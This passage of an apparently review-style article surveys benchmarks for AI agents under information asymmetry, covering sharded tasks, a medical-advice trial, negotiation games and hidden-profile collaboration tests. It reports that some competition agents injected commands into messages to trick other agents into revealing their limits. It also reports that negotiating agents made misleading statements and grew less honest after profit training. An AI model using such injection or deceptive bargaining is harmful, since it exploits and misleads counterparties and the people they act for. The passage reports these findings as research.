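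When working from its notes, Qwen3-4B improved from 37% to 88% on school maths problems like those in its training, and from 26% to 64% on harder problems that it had not trained on. The researchers also trained models on the full history instead of notes. When both kinds of model could see the full history at test time, the ones that had learned to take notes still scored 15 to 36 points higher, so the benefit doesn't come only from having less to read.

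This suggests that much of the loss comes from habits that training can change. But the experiment was easier than ordinary sharding because the user repeated the main question on every turn, which made it clear what the facts were for. It also covered only one family of models.

Other researchers use a model's own single-turn answers to teach it to handle conversations. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) tried this on five models and concluded that the gap that appears when a task is revealed gradually can largely be closed. Chen and colleagues used a similar method on Intent-Eval and raised the average score of four models by 10.8 points. But Qwen3-8B's maths score in the Retained condition fell from 38% to 23%, so it got worse at ignoring a rejected proposal.

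### A user who volunteers everything

In all these sharding experiments, the user supplies the missing facts whether or not the agent asks for them. Laban and Hayashi's simulator tries to choose a shard that fits the agent's last message, but an agent that never asks a question can still have every fact by the end. Agent A from the airline example, which never asks passengers what they want, could score 95% on a sharded test because each passenger would eventually tell it anyway.

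Sharding therefore mainly tests whether an agent can combine facts that arrive separately. It also partly tests noticing, since a model that detects missing information can hold back its answer. It does not test elicitation, and it does not test strategy, because the simulated user has no reason to hide anything and no interests that conflict with the agent's.

Laban and Hayashi think their results probably understate the problem, because real users may never provide everything that a task needs. But sharding is harsher than real life in some respects. They cite a study in which people entering a fully specified task into a chat window included all of it 34% of the time, whereas a sharded user never does so in the first message. Only a test with people can show whether sharding understates or overstates the problem overall.

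### A trial with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in the UK, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario and answered what kind of care they needed, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and which medical conditions they thought were relevant. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions for each scenario, and an answer to the second question counted as correct if it named at least one of them.

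Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group produced 600 answers.

When the researchers gave the models the whole scenario and asked them directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose care about as well as the people using the models and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

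The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users, because a longer list is more likely to contain a correct condition, and people listed only 1.33 conditions on average. That doesn't explain why the groups with a model did worse than the control group.

Information went missing in both directions. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out something important. The user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One person with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two people with a brain haemorrhage scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o sent that person to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues point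 out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter.

Even more information was lost on the way back to the user. A relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, but in about half of those conversations or more, it never reached the user's final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions users finally listed, 39% were correct, so users were barely better than chance at picking the correct suggestions. Agents that give advice have to make it clear enough to use, a problem that an agent avoids when it completes the task itself, such as by booking a flight.

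The experiment ran between August and October 2024, and today's models are much stronger. They may also be better at asking questions, but higher medical exam scores would not be evidence of that. Bean and colleagues compared the participants' results with the same models' scores on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

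Simulated patients did not predict the results either. The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, but they did not do well in the same scenarios as people. For choosing the right care, the two groups' results were weakly related across scenarios. These comparisons are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model. The simulated patients' choices were also much more uniform than people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right care either every time or never.

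## How is negotiation tested when each side's limit is secret?

Someone haggling over a price has a reason to withhold facts, unlike the simulated users in the sharding experiments. A negotiation test therefore has to measure how well an agent works out the other side's limit while keeping its own secret.

### How to score a deal

Most of these tests use a simple game in which a buyer and a seller bargain over one item. The buyer's secret limit is *b* and the seller's is *s*. If they agree on a price *p*, the buyer gains *b* − *p* and the seller gains *p* − *s*. If they don't agree, both get nothing. The prices from *s* to *b* form the zone of possible agreement, which exists only when *b* is at least as high as *s*.

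An agent is individually rational if it never accepts a price beyond its own limit. Its surplus share is its gain divided by the total surplus, which is the buyer's limit *b* minus the seller's limit *s*. Suppose the buyer's limit is $100, the seller's is $60 and they settle on $85. The total surplus is $40. The buyer gets $15 (37.5%) and the seller gets $25 (62.5%). The deal rate is the share of negotiations that end in agreement.

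Reaching a deal is only good when a worthwhile one exists. If the buyer will pay at most $60 and the seller will accept no less than $80, a deal at $70 costs each of them $10, so they should walk away. A raw deal rate counts that deal as a success. If a third of a test's cases are like this, an agent that agrees to everything scores 100% and a perfect agent scores 67%.

| Buyer's limit | Seller's limit | Outcome | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
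|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $60 | Deal at $85 | $15 | $25 |
| $100 | $60 | No deal | $0 | $0 |
| $60 | $80 | Deal at $70 | −$10 | −$10 |
| $60 | $80 | Deal at $55 | $5 | −$25 |
| $60 | $80 | No deal | $0 | $0 |

In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues score negotiations where a deal is possible separately from those where none is. When a deal is possible, they multiply the deal rate by the average share of the surplus the agent gets in the deals it makes. An agent that closes 90% of the possible deals and gets half the surplus in each captures 45% of the available surplus. The frontier models they tested closed nearly all the possible deals but differed in how much of the surplus they took, so even a properly calculated deal rate no longer distinguishes strong models.

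### Why even perfect bargainers miss deals

Economic theory shows that even an ideal pair of agents sometimes cannot close every worthwhile deal. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) analysed a game in which each side secretly writes down one price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint.

Suppose each limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, and both players know this. Writing down your true limit is a mistake, because your own number affects the price. In the best-known solution, the players use these rules:

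bid = ⅔*b* + 8⅓  and  ask = ⅔*s* + 25.

Neither player can do better on average by changing strategy while the other keeps theirs. A buyer with a limit of $100 bids $75, a seller with a limit of $60 asks $65, and they trade at $70. But if the buyer's limit is $80, the buyer bids only about $62, which is below the seller's ask, and they miss a deal worth $20. Under these rules, the players trade only when the buyer's limit is at least $25 above the seller's, so they complete 56% of the worthwhile deals. The deals they miss are small, so they still collect 84% of the total surplus.

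Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no set of rules can guarantee every worthwhile trade if the players are self-interested, take part voluntarily and get no outside subsidy. Their result applies when the two ranges of limits overlap, so that the players can't be sure a worthwhile deal exists. In the $0 to $100 example, the best possible rules achieve 84% of the potential gains from trade.

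A tester can therefore compare the surplus agents collect with the full surplus or with what self-interested players could collect. Language models may beat the second figure, because the theorem doesn't apply to players who give away more than they need to. A very high deal rate can be a sign that agents are easy to exploit.

The theorem also doesn't apply when the designers choose limits that always allow a deal. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) always draw the seller's limit from the lower half of a price range and the buyer's from the upper half. Both sides can always accept the middle price, so the agents' deal rate of at least 97.5% isn't very informative.

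### Telling an offer from a remark

To calculate any of these scores, a tester needs to know what the two sides agreed. In free conversation, "these usually go for $70" might be an offer, a hint or a comment on the market. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, by the economist Dirk Bergemann and colleagues, avoids this ambiguity by using the separate tools for talking and offering described earlier. Only the offer tool creates a binding price. Agents can also look up past prices or quit. Ordinary code then computes every gain, loss and concession from the log.

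Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, used a language model to extract the final terms from each conversation. A second model repeated the job on 300 negotiations and disagreed about only one payment. In that contract, GPT-4o-mini had given a price per unit instead of the total. A search of all the negotiations found four such cases, too few to affect the results.

### Why firm openings won

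Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament with five models from 2025: o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 items, for a total of 25 pairings and 15,000 negotiations. A worthwhile deal existed for only 400 of the items. The seller named a price first, and the two sides had up to ten rounds.

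o3 had both the largest surplus share and the highest deal rate in each role, although a tough bargainer might be expected to lose more deals. As a seller, it took 77.0% of the surplus and closed 95.6% of the possible deals. As a buyer, it took 47.2% and closed 98.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded faster than any other buyer and did worst on both measures, with 24.3% of the surplus and 86.4% of the deals.

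As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its limit on average, while the others opened at about twice theirs. In each round after that, o3 gave up 55% of the remaining distance to its limit. With a limit of $60, a seller following those averages would ask for about $182, then $115, then $85. A buyer with a limit of $100 could not accept until the third price, but one with a limit of $120 might accept the second.

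Buyers who give in early pay more, so the seller charges different buyers different prices without learning their limits directly. Economists call this price discrimination. As a seller, o3 took 88.4% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 67.7% from another copy of itself.

The tournament does not prove that high openings cause good results, because the five models differ in many other ways. Lowering the price after a high opening also seems to matter. As a seller, Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded more slowly than o3 and took almost as much of the surplus (72.6%), but it had the lowest deal rate of any seller (91.7%). Every agent was also advised in its instructions to open high and concede gradually, so the tournament partly measured how well models follow that advice.

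When no worthwhile deal existed, the agents nearly always walked away. Depending on the model, sellers accepted a loss in 0% to 2.3% of these cases. But the rate also depended heavily on the buyer. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 accepted a loss in 11.5% of cases. o3 hardly ever lost money in these deals, so most of them resembled the $55 deal in the table, where the seller bears the whole loss.

### What delay costs

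Liang and Xu had AI agents bargain over a supply contract. The buyer is a shop that knows whether demand for a product will be high or low. The seller, who can make the product for $30 a unit, doesn't know. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment. In the main experiment, each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated with itself 240 times. The models reached agreement in 98.9% of the negotiations and captured 95.4% of the best possible surplus. Ideal players would capture practically all of it, because only one side has private information and a worthwhile deal always exists.

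But the agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideal players. Their instructions included discount factors, which reduce the value of a deal with each round of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a gain of $100 in the first round is worth $90 in the second and $81 in the third. After this adjustment, the agents kept only 66.2% of the best possible surplus. The loss from discounting ranged from 21% to 34% of that surplus, depending on the factors used.

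Discounting also changes which models look best. Qwen3-Max and Gemini 2.5 Flash both captured 98.7% of the surplus before discounting. After discounting, Qwen3-Max, which took 3.75 rounds, kept 50.8%, the lowest of the nine models, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which took 2.45 rounds, kept 79.3%, the highest. Liang and Xu treat discounting as a stress test rather than an estimate of real losses from delay. Delay may matter little when two programs can exchange another offer in seconds, but if a manager has to approve each offer, two extra rounds could easily take days.

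Part of the delay comes from the sellers' first offers. An ideal seller starts with an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept, so it learns from the answer which kind of buyer it is facing. The models' first offers averaged about 60 units, halfway between the 80 that suits a high-demand buyer and the 40 that suits a low-demand one. An offer of that size suits neither buyer, and the seller learns less from the answer.

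Among the three weakest models, 19.2% of negotiations ended in an agreement that lost money for one side, compared with 0.6% in the middle group and none among the three strongest. Most of these deals came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models that do not reason at length before answering. Usually the buyer had agreed to pay more than the goods were likely to bring in. The buyer has to calculate its limit for each quantity, which gives it more chances to make a mistake than in a negotiation over price alone, where an agent only has to compare the price with its limit.

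Results from a model bargaining with itself can also mislead. Qwen3-Max took 91% of the surplus as a buyer, but the seller was also Qwen3-Max. As a seller against the top models from OpenAI and Google, it kept only 27%.

### What the final price leaves out

You can't tell from a final price of $85 how well either side did unless you know the limits. Even then, as with the two car sellers earlier, you can't tell how the agents reached that price. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) therefore looked at the whole sequence of offers. They took the results of an earlier experiment in which people negotiated a house sale, and had four small OpenAI models negotiate the same sale 100 times each. The seller's limit was $225,000 and the buyer's was $235,000.

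People typically settled at $230,000, midway between the two limits. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, the seller's limit, so the seller gained nothing. In the transcripts, GPT-4.1-mini often revealed its limit early when selling, against its instructions, which helps explain the low price. The models also made poor use of an advantage. When the researchers gave one side a better alternative and more time, GPT-4o-mini's median price stayed at $225,000 whether the stronger side was the seller or the buyer.

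To compare styles of concession, Shah and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

*y* = *d* + *m* tanh(*ax* − *c*),

where *y* is the offer at turn *x* and *a* sets how quickly the offers move. (They write *b* for *m*, but *b* is the buyer's limit here.) Their rigidity index is 1 − 1.32/(|*a*|*T*), where *T* is the number of turns. It is close to 1 for someone who makes nearly all their concessions in one short burst and close to 0 for someone who concedes steadily. People averaged 0.64 as buyers and 0.72 as sellers, while GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer. These figures are rough, because the negotiations lasted only five or six turns and the curve has four adjustable numbers. Shah and colleagues also conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but four small models are weak evidence for that, and the two larger studies above found the opposite.

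A poor price can also result from a wrong guess about the other side. In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues have each agent report what it believes about its counterpart's limit, urgency and attitude, and compare these reports with the true values. The counterpart is a program with fixed rules, so they can calculate what an ideal reasoner would believe after each message. They then run the same negotiations with the agent unaided, given those ideal beliefs, and told the truth.

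Suppose an agent gains $20 on its own, $26 when given the ideal beliefs and $30 when told everything, while the best possible strategy gains $34. Of the $14 shortfall, $6 comes from drawing poor conclusions, $4 from uncertainty that no reasoning could have removed, and $4 from bargaining badly even with full knowledge. This comparison extends the matched conditions described earlier and would help a developer decide which problem to work on.

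The final price also doesn't show which tactics an agent used. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents then held about 120,000 negotiations. Those that took the most value used instructions called Inject+Voss. They put commands in their messages that tricked other agents into revealing what they would accept, then kept pressing for those terms. A ranking by price would have put this entry first, but it came in the bottom 4% when agents rated their counterparts.

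Agents instructed to be warmer made more deals but gained less from each, while more dominant agents gained more from the deals they made. The best all-round entry instructed its agent to work out its own goals, its walk-away price and the other side's likely priorities before bargaining, and included protection against attempts to extract this plan.

### Do the agents lie, and does it pay?

*Used Car Salesbots?* extends Chatterjee and Samuelson's bargaining game to as many as six rounds. In each round, both sides name a price and send a message at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint once the bid reaches the ask. Miceli-Barone and colleagues varied who knew the other side's limit: both, only the buyer, only the seller, or neither. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each negotiated with a copy of itself over cheap groceries.

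In all five models, the side that knew both limits got less than half of the surplus, although theory predicts that it should get most of it. When only the seller knew both limits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 70% of the surplus as the uninformed buyer. When only the buyer knew both, Claude took 68% as the uninformed seller. The researchers think that the uninformed side opened with an ambitious price and the informed side conceded towards it, which would fit the success of high openings in the tournament. The theoretical prediction applies only loosely to this game, though, because it comes from games in which the informed side can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer or use delay as a signal, while here both sides name prices at the same time.

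A judge model rated the informed side's honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 means outright lies and 2 means withholding information without lying. Every model averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, which corresponds to misleading but technically true statements. In one case, a seller with a limit of $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price barely above its cost. The uninformed side was slightly too trusting on average.

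The misleading talk did not win the informed side a good price. Honesty might have done even worse, but the experiment had no honest version of the agents to test this. The researchers also found that less honest models earned no more than others, but this result was almost guaranteed, because a model that plays both sides averages half the surplus in every deal, however much it lies.

### What happens when agents train for profit

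Bergemann and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models in two stages. In the supervised stage, the models learned to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with itself. In the reinforcement stage, the models negotiated each case eight times with GPT-4.1, and training reinforced the behavior in attempts that scored above the average of the eight.

The two training stages had opposite effects. Imitation made the models hold out for better terms. When buying from GPT-4.1, the smaller model raised its share of the surplus from 22.4% to 40.8%. The larger model also got better prices as a seller, but its deal rate fell from 97.3% to 49.3%. It took at most about 68% of the surplus in the deals it closed, so it captured at most about a third of the total surplus available, compared with 38% before training. Reinforcement raised the larger model's deal rate to 99.0%, but its prices fell back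 to about where they had started. The smaller model's share as a buyer also fell, to 20.4%.

The cause seems to be the scoring used in training. An agent earned points for its share of the surplus in a good deal, and none for walking away or for making a deal at a loss. If the buyer's limit was $60 and the seller's was $80, a seller who accepted $70 got the same result on this part of the score as one who refused. Agreeing to a deal could therefore raise this part of the score but never lower it. In cases with no worthwhile deal, the smaller model accepted a loss as a seller 4.0% of the time before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4.0% again after reinforcement. Against o3-mini, which it had not met in training, the rate after reinforcement was 6.5%. Bergemann and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for deals beyond the agent's limit.

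Miceli-Barone and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, and their agents did become tougher. After training as a buyer, Qwen3-8B moved the price in its own favour by about 45% of the surplus. This was probably an easier test, because the opponent was an untrained copy of the same small model and every case had room for a deal, so the agent never needed to learn when to walk away.

The trained agents also became less honest, although the training did not directly reward lying. On the judge's scale, honesty fell by 0.35 points for buyers and by up to 0.72 for sellers. One trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money. When the researchers trained one model to play both roles, it made fewer deals with itself than before, and the two sides together were worse off.

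### Contracts with more than a price

Negotiating over price only divides the surplus, but negotiating over other terms can increase it. Suppose each extra month on a lease is worth $40 to the landlord and costs the tenant $10 in lost flexibility. Extending the lease by 12 months creates $360 of value, which they can share by lowering the rent.

*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents AgenticPay, a set of 160 such tasks covering shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and flat rentals. Each side has hidden preferences about terms such as delivery speed or lease length. The five models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, ran out of time in only 0.6% to 8.2% of tasks, but their deals left 33% to 43% of the possible joint value unclaimed. Agents can therefore reach agreement reliably and still be poor at discovering the other side's preferences.

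The benchmark's main score rewards an equal split as well as the total value captured. A deal that captures all the value but divides it 90 to 10 gets only about 49 out of 100, so Gemini's top score of 42.3 doesn't mean that it captured 42% of the value. The average score fell from 36.4 with one buyer and one seller to 30.7 in markets with more buyers or sellers. Some of that drop may come from the choice of partner, since the scoring in larger markets compares each deal with the best deal any pair could have made.

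### A market with real goods

In all these experiments, the designers invented the limits and nobody received any goods. In December 2025, 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic let agents trade their actual belongings for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) began with Claude interviewing each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, and at what price. Each agent had $100 to spend and could not consult its owner once trading began.

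Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people. In one run, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants exchanged the goods afterwards. The other three runs were for comparison only. One again used only Opus, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. The evidence on model strength therefore comes from agreements that nobody carried out, although the participants did not know which run was real until they had completed a survey.

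For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12, but they may be somewhat overestimated, because Anthropic could only compare completed sales and Opus may have been better at finding promising trades. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals almost the same for both models, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. That split could easily be chance, but a survey of so few people could also have missed a modest real preference.

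In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices, whereas instructions mattered a lot in the 2025 competition. This may be because the competitors had days to test and refine their instructions, while most people in Project Deal probably only mentioned a preference in a short interview.

A pilot like this can show that agents can complete real trades, and that a stronger model can get better prices without the other people feeling cheated. But the participants were colleagues who volunteered, and the market was not very competitive, so the pilot can't show how large the advantage would be among strangers or companies. It also can't measure surplus shares as precisely as a simulator, because the limits people give in an interview may not be their real ones.

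On the other hand, it tests whether an agent can find out what its own side wants, which the simulators do not. For example, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

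## How is collaboration tested when each partner knows only part?

Groups of people often fail to share what each member knows, even when they all want the same outcome and, unlike negotiators, have no reason to keep facts secret. Researchers now test AI agents with a method that psychologists developed to measure this failure.

### The hidden profile

The method, which psychologists call a hidden profile, goes back to an experiment that Stasser and Titus published in 1985. Everyone in a group gets some facts that favour a wrong option. Each member also gets a fact or two that nobody else has, and the group can identify the right option only by combining these private facts. Members don't know which of their facts are private. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) cite a review of 25 years of such experiments, which found that groups discuss shared facts much more than private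 ones, and choose correctly less often than groups whose members all start with all the facts.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, turned the method into HiddenBench, a benchmark for groups of language models. In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate a village. They share seven facts, and each agent also has one fact that the others don't.

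| Destination | What all four agents know | What only one agent knows |
|---|---|---|
| West City | A bridge leads there. Its hotels are ready with supplies. | Agent 1: the river is just below the bridge. Agent 2: a dam upstream is about to release water. |
| East Town | A tunnel leads there. It offers shelter and volunteers. | Agent 3: a supply truck was heading for the tunnel. Agent 4: a massive fire is blocking the truck. |
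| North Hill | A driveway and walking trails lead there. Its school is usable but lacks privacy. A mudslide blocks the trails. | Nothing |

On the shared facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice. Agent 1's fact is mildly reassuring on its own, because the river has not reached the bridge, but combined with agent 2's it means the bridge is about to flood. Agent 3's truck and agent 4's fire together mean the tunnel is blocked. That leaves the driveway to North Hill, which is the right answer. If only agents 1 and 2 share their facts, the group will rule out West City and probably choose East Town, which is also wrong.

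### How the groups did

HiddenBench has 65 tasks. The researchers wrote three, adapted five from published experiments and selected the other 57 from 200 candidates that GPT-4.1 wrote. They tested the candidates on GPT-4.1 agents that had not yet talked to each other. They kept a task if the agents solved it at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own share. The first condition removes tasks that are hard even with full information, and the second removes tasks that an agent can solve without its partners.

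The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, with every agent in a group running the same model. On average, 30.1% of agents voted for the right option after group discussion, compared with 80.7% of single agents given all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67.1% in groups and 98.1% with full information. Groups of GPT-5 Nano did no better after discussion than before. These models all date from 2025 or earlier.

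People took part in a smaller comparison, on the three tasks that the researchers wrote themselves.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 was better than people at reasoning from the full set of facts but worse at assembling them. Discussion closed about 54% of the gap to full-information performance for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. The human figures are rough because they come from only 24 groups of four. People also had an incentive to try, since each earned a dollar for a correct answer and another if the whole group got it right.

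### Agents that don't mention what they know

A group can fail because its members never mention their private facts, or because they mention them and nobody draws the right conclusion. To tell these failures apart, Li, Naito and Shirado made every agent put everything it knew into its first message. On 18 of the tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%, so the agents could usually combine the facts once they had them. Adding an agent that only summarised what the others had said helped much less, especially with GPT-4.1, which reached 24.1%.

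In the transcripts, weaker groups agreed on a destination before they had shared their private facts. Agents in the better groups noticed when a partner's fact was new to them and asked for more.

Asking the agents to share was less effective than forcing them to. On the three hand-written tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 36.7% when told that members might have different information, and 46.7% when told to share all of it. The standard instructions may be part of the problem, because they ask for replies of one or two sentences. An agent that follows them is unlikely to list eight facts in one reply, although it gets several turns.

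The researchers then tried a short protocol. In each of two rounds, every agent gives one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summarises the best evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. With this protocol, three models scored between 73% and 80% on the 18 tasks.

The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because the starting scores on those 18 tasks are strangely low. GPT-4.1 started at 3.7%, but it averaged 32% across the benchmark's 58 four-agent tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 17.3%, but it averaged 55% on the benchmark as a whole. The scores with the protocol are still well above those averages.

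Telling one agent to argue against the others had mixed results. GPT-4.1's score on the hand-written tasks rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 88.9% to 30.6%. Groups that already share information well seem to gain nothing from an assigned dissenter.

Larger groups did worse. Discussion added 35 points to GPT-4.1's score in groups of three but less than one point in groups of seven. This could happen even if agents share just as readily in larger groups, because more facts have to come up. If each private fact has an 80% chance of coming up, four facts all come up 41% of the time and seven only 21% of the time. The trend is also uneven, with a gain of 6 points in groups of five and 20 in groups of six. Each group size had its own tasks, in some cases only five.

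### Do newer models still fail?

Babu and colleagues still found this gap in 2026 when they ran HiddenBench with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model scored 95.4% when given all the facts but only 43.1% after an ordinary discussion in which agents took turns.

HiddenBench's tasks are short invented stories, so the problem might be limited to such stories. For *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built team problems from real contracts, company filings, medical papers and software. For each problem, they looked for a set of key facts that together support the right decision but leave it unsettled if any one is removed. They either gave the whole set to one model or split it among a team so that each member had one fact. Across eight models, including GPT-5.5, teams succeeded 22.9 percentage points less often than single models. When team members had to find their key facts in the source documents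 themselves, success fell by another 19.9 points.

The first gap may be slightly overstated for GPT-5.5, because the researchers kept only problems it had solved at least once with all the key facts, which favours its single-agent score.

*Sanzaru* (Li, An and Du, 2026) restricts how the partners can communicate as well as what they know. Three agents defuse a bomb by cutting the right wires. One can see the bomb but not hear, one has the manual but can only gesture with hand emoji, and one has the cutters but cannot see. The simulator decides the outcome based on which wires the third agent cuts. In one example, the agent with the manual signals "wire 3", its partner reads the gesture as "yes", and the bomb goes off.

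GPT-5.6 Luna defused 90% of the bombs when one agent had every view, the manual and the cutters, but only 41% as a team of three. This gap reflects both the split information and the need to invent a sign language, and its size varied greatly between puzzles. When the light on the bomb changed colour every round, the single agent always succeeded, while the team succeeded in 28% of the easier versions and none of the harder ones. When the agents had to remember an earlier sequence of flashes, the single agent did no better than the team on the easier versions, at 44%. The difficulty in that puzzle was mostly memory, which could not be inferred from the team score alone.

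Success rates across the seven models ranged from 20% for Qwen 3.8 Flash to 86% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The ranking isn't fair, because the researchers switched off extended reasoning in three models to save money, and Qwen's score rose to about 60% with it on. But the top score shows that a current model can coordinate well under awkward conditions.

### Partners who see and do different things

In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) compare several kinds of asymmetry in one test. Two GPT-4o agents have 30 turns to solve a visual puzzle by exchanging messages. The researchers ran 100 conversations for each of four puzzles, and later another 50 per puzzle with extra instructions.

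| Puzzle | How the partners differ | Success | With extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangrams | One sees a sequence of four abstract figures, and the other has to reproduce it | 34% | 46% |
| Map | One sees the map, and the other moves | 55% | 68% |
| Grid | Both see the grid, but one can place only X and the other only O | 73% | 80% |
| Scenes | Each sees the same scene with two different objects missing | 80% | 88% |
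| All four | | 60.5% | 70.5% |

The researchers had GPT-4o list the errors in every conversation and sorted the 1,621 errors into six types. The most common was failing to check the state of the task, at 35%. In one grid puzzle, a tool reported one remaining difference, but both agents declared the grids identical and blamed the tool. Ignoring feedback made up 21% of the errors, unclear communication 17%, and losing track of earlier attempts 15%. Misread images and poor spatial reasoning accounted for about 6% each.

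Failing to check was the most common error, but ignoring feedback was more closely linked to unsuccessful conversations. Failures to check appeared in 89% of successful conversations and 70% of unsuccessful ones, so agents often recovered from them. Ignored feedback appeared in 22% of successful conversations and 79% of unsuccessful ones. In one tangram puzzle, an agent submitted a sequence, learned that two figures were wrong, tried another, and then went back to the first. Longer conversations may partly explain the link, since failing conversations last longer and give agents more feedback to ignore.

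The extra instructions had one rule, such as never resubmitting a rejected answer, for each type of error. Overall success rose by 10 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.019), but the gain on any single puzzle could be due to chance. The experiment did not test equally long instructions that didn't target these errors, so the rules may have helped mainly by making the agents more careful.

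PARLEY tests only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so its success rates are weak evidence about current agents. Its human baselines, such as 78% to 96% for tangrams, come from related experiments with different formats and participants, and Hernandez and Wilson treat them as a rough guide. PARLEY also has no version in which one agent sees everything, so GPT-4o's poor tangram score could reflect trouble seeing abstract figures as much as trouble describing them to a partner.

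### What feedback adds

A simpler puzzle makes it easier to vary one thing at a time. In *AsymPuzl* (Cadet, Koh and Chin, 2025), Alice knows only the order of some shapes and Bob knows only their colours, but each has to fill in a complete board. The researchers varied how much feedback the agents got after each turn. The table gives the share of 30 five-piece puzzles that each of three mid-range models solved.

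| Feedback to each agent | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 67% | 53% |
| Whether its own board is right | 47% | 73% | 93% |
| Which positions on its own board are wrong | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Whether each board is right | 80% | 83% | 90% |
| Which positions on each board are wrong | 57% | 37% | 97% |

Detailed feedback about an agent's own board helped all three models. When the feedback also gave details about the partner's board, Claude 3.5's score was less than half as high as when agents were told only whether each board was right or wrong. Cadet and colleagues suggest that the agents had too much information and too little context, because Alice learns that Bob's third position is wrong but can't see what he put there. GPT-4o's score also dropped, but with only 30 puzzles that could be chance, and OSS-120B did slightly better with the extra detail. Designers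 should still be careful about adding feedback, because it can change how the models rank.

GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 agents solved every puzzle under all conditions, usually in two turns, by sending their partners everything they knew. At the other extreme, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved every five-piece puzzle when one agent had all the information, but none when two agents each had only part of it and had to share.

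### Asking and telling

An agent can share a fact by volunteering it or by answering a question. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests which matters more, using a tabletop version of Einstein puzzles, a type of logic puzzle. Two agents sit on opposite sides of a table and sort objects into four corner bins. Each can reach only its own side and the middle, and each has half of the rules (for example, that two objects belong in the same bin). Every message and every placement uses a turn.

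The researchers trained small models to play under four sets of communication rules. They also tried adding a checking program, which filtered out moves that broke the game's rules or conflicted with what the agent already knew. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B when it reasoned step by step:

| What both agents may do | Success without the checker | Success with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Ask and volunteer facts | 59% | 89% |
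| Ask, and answer when asked | 57% | 83% |
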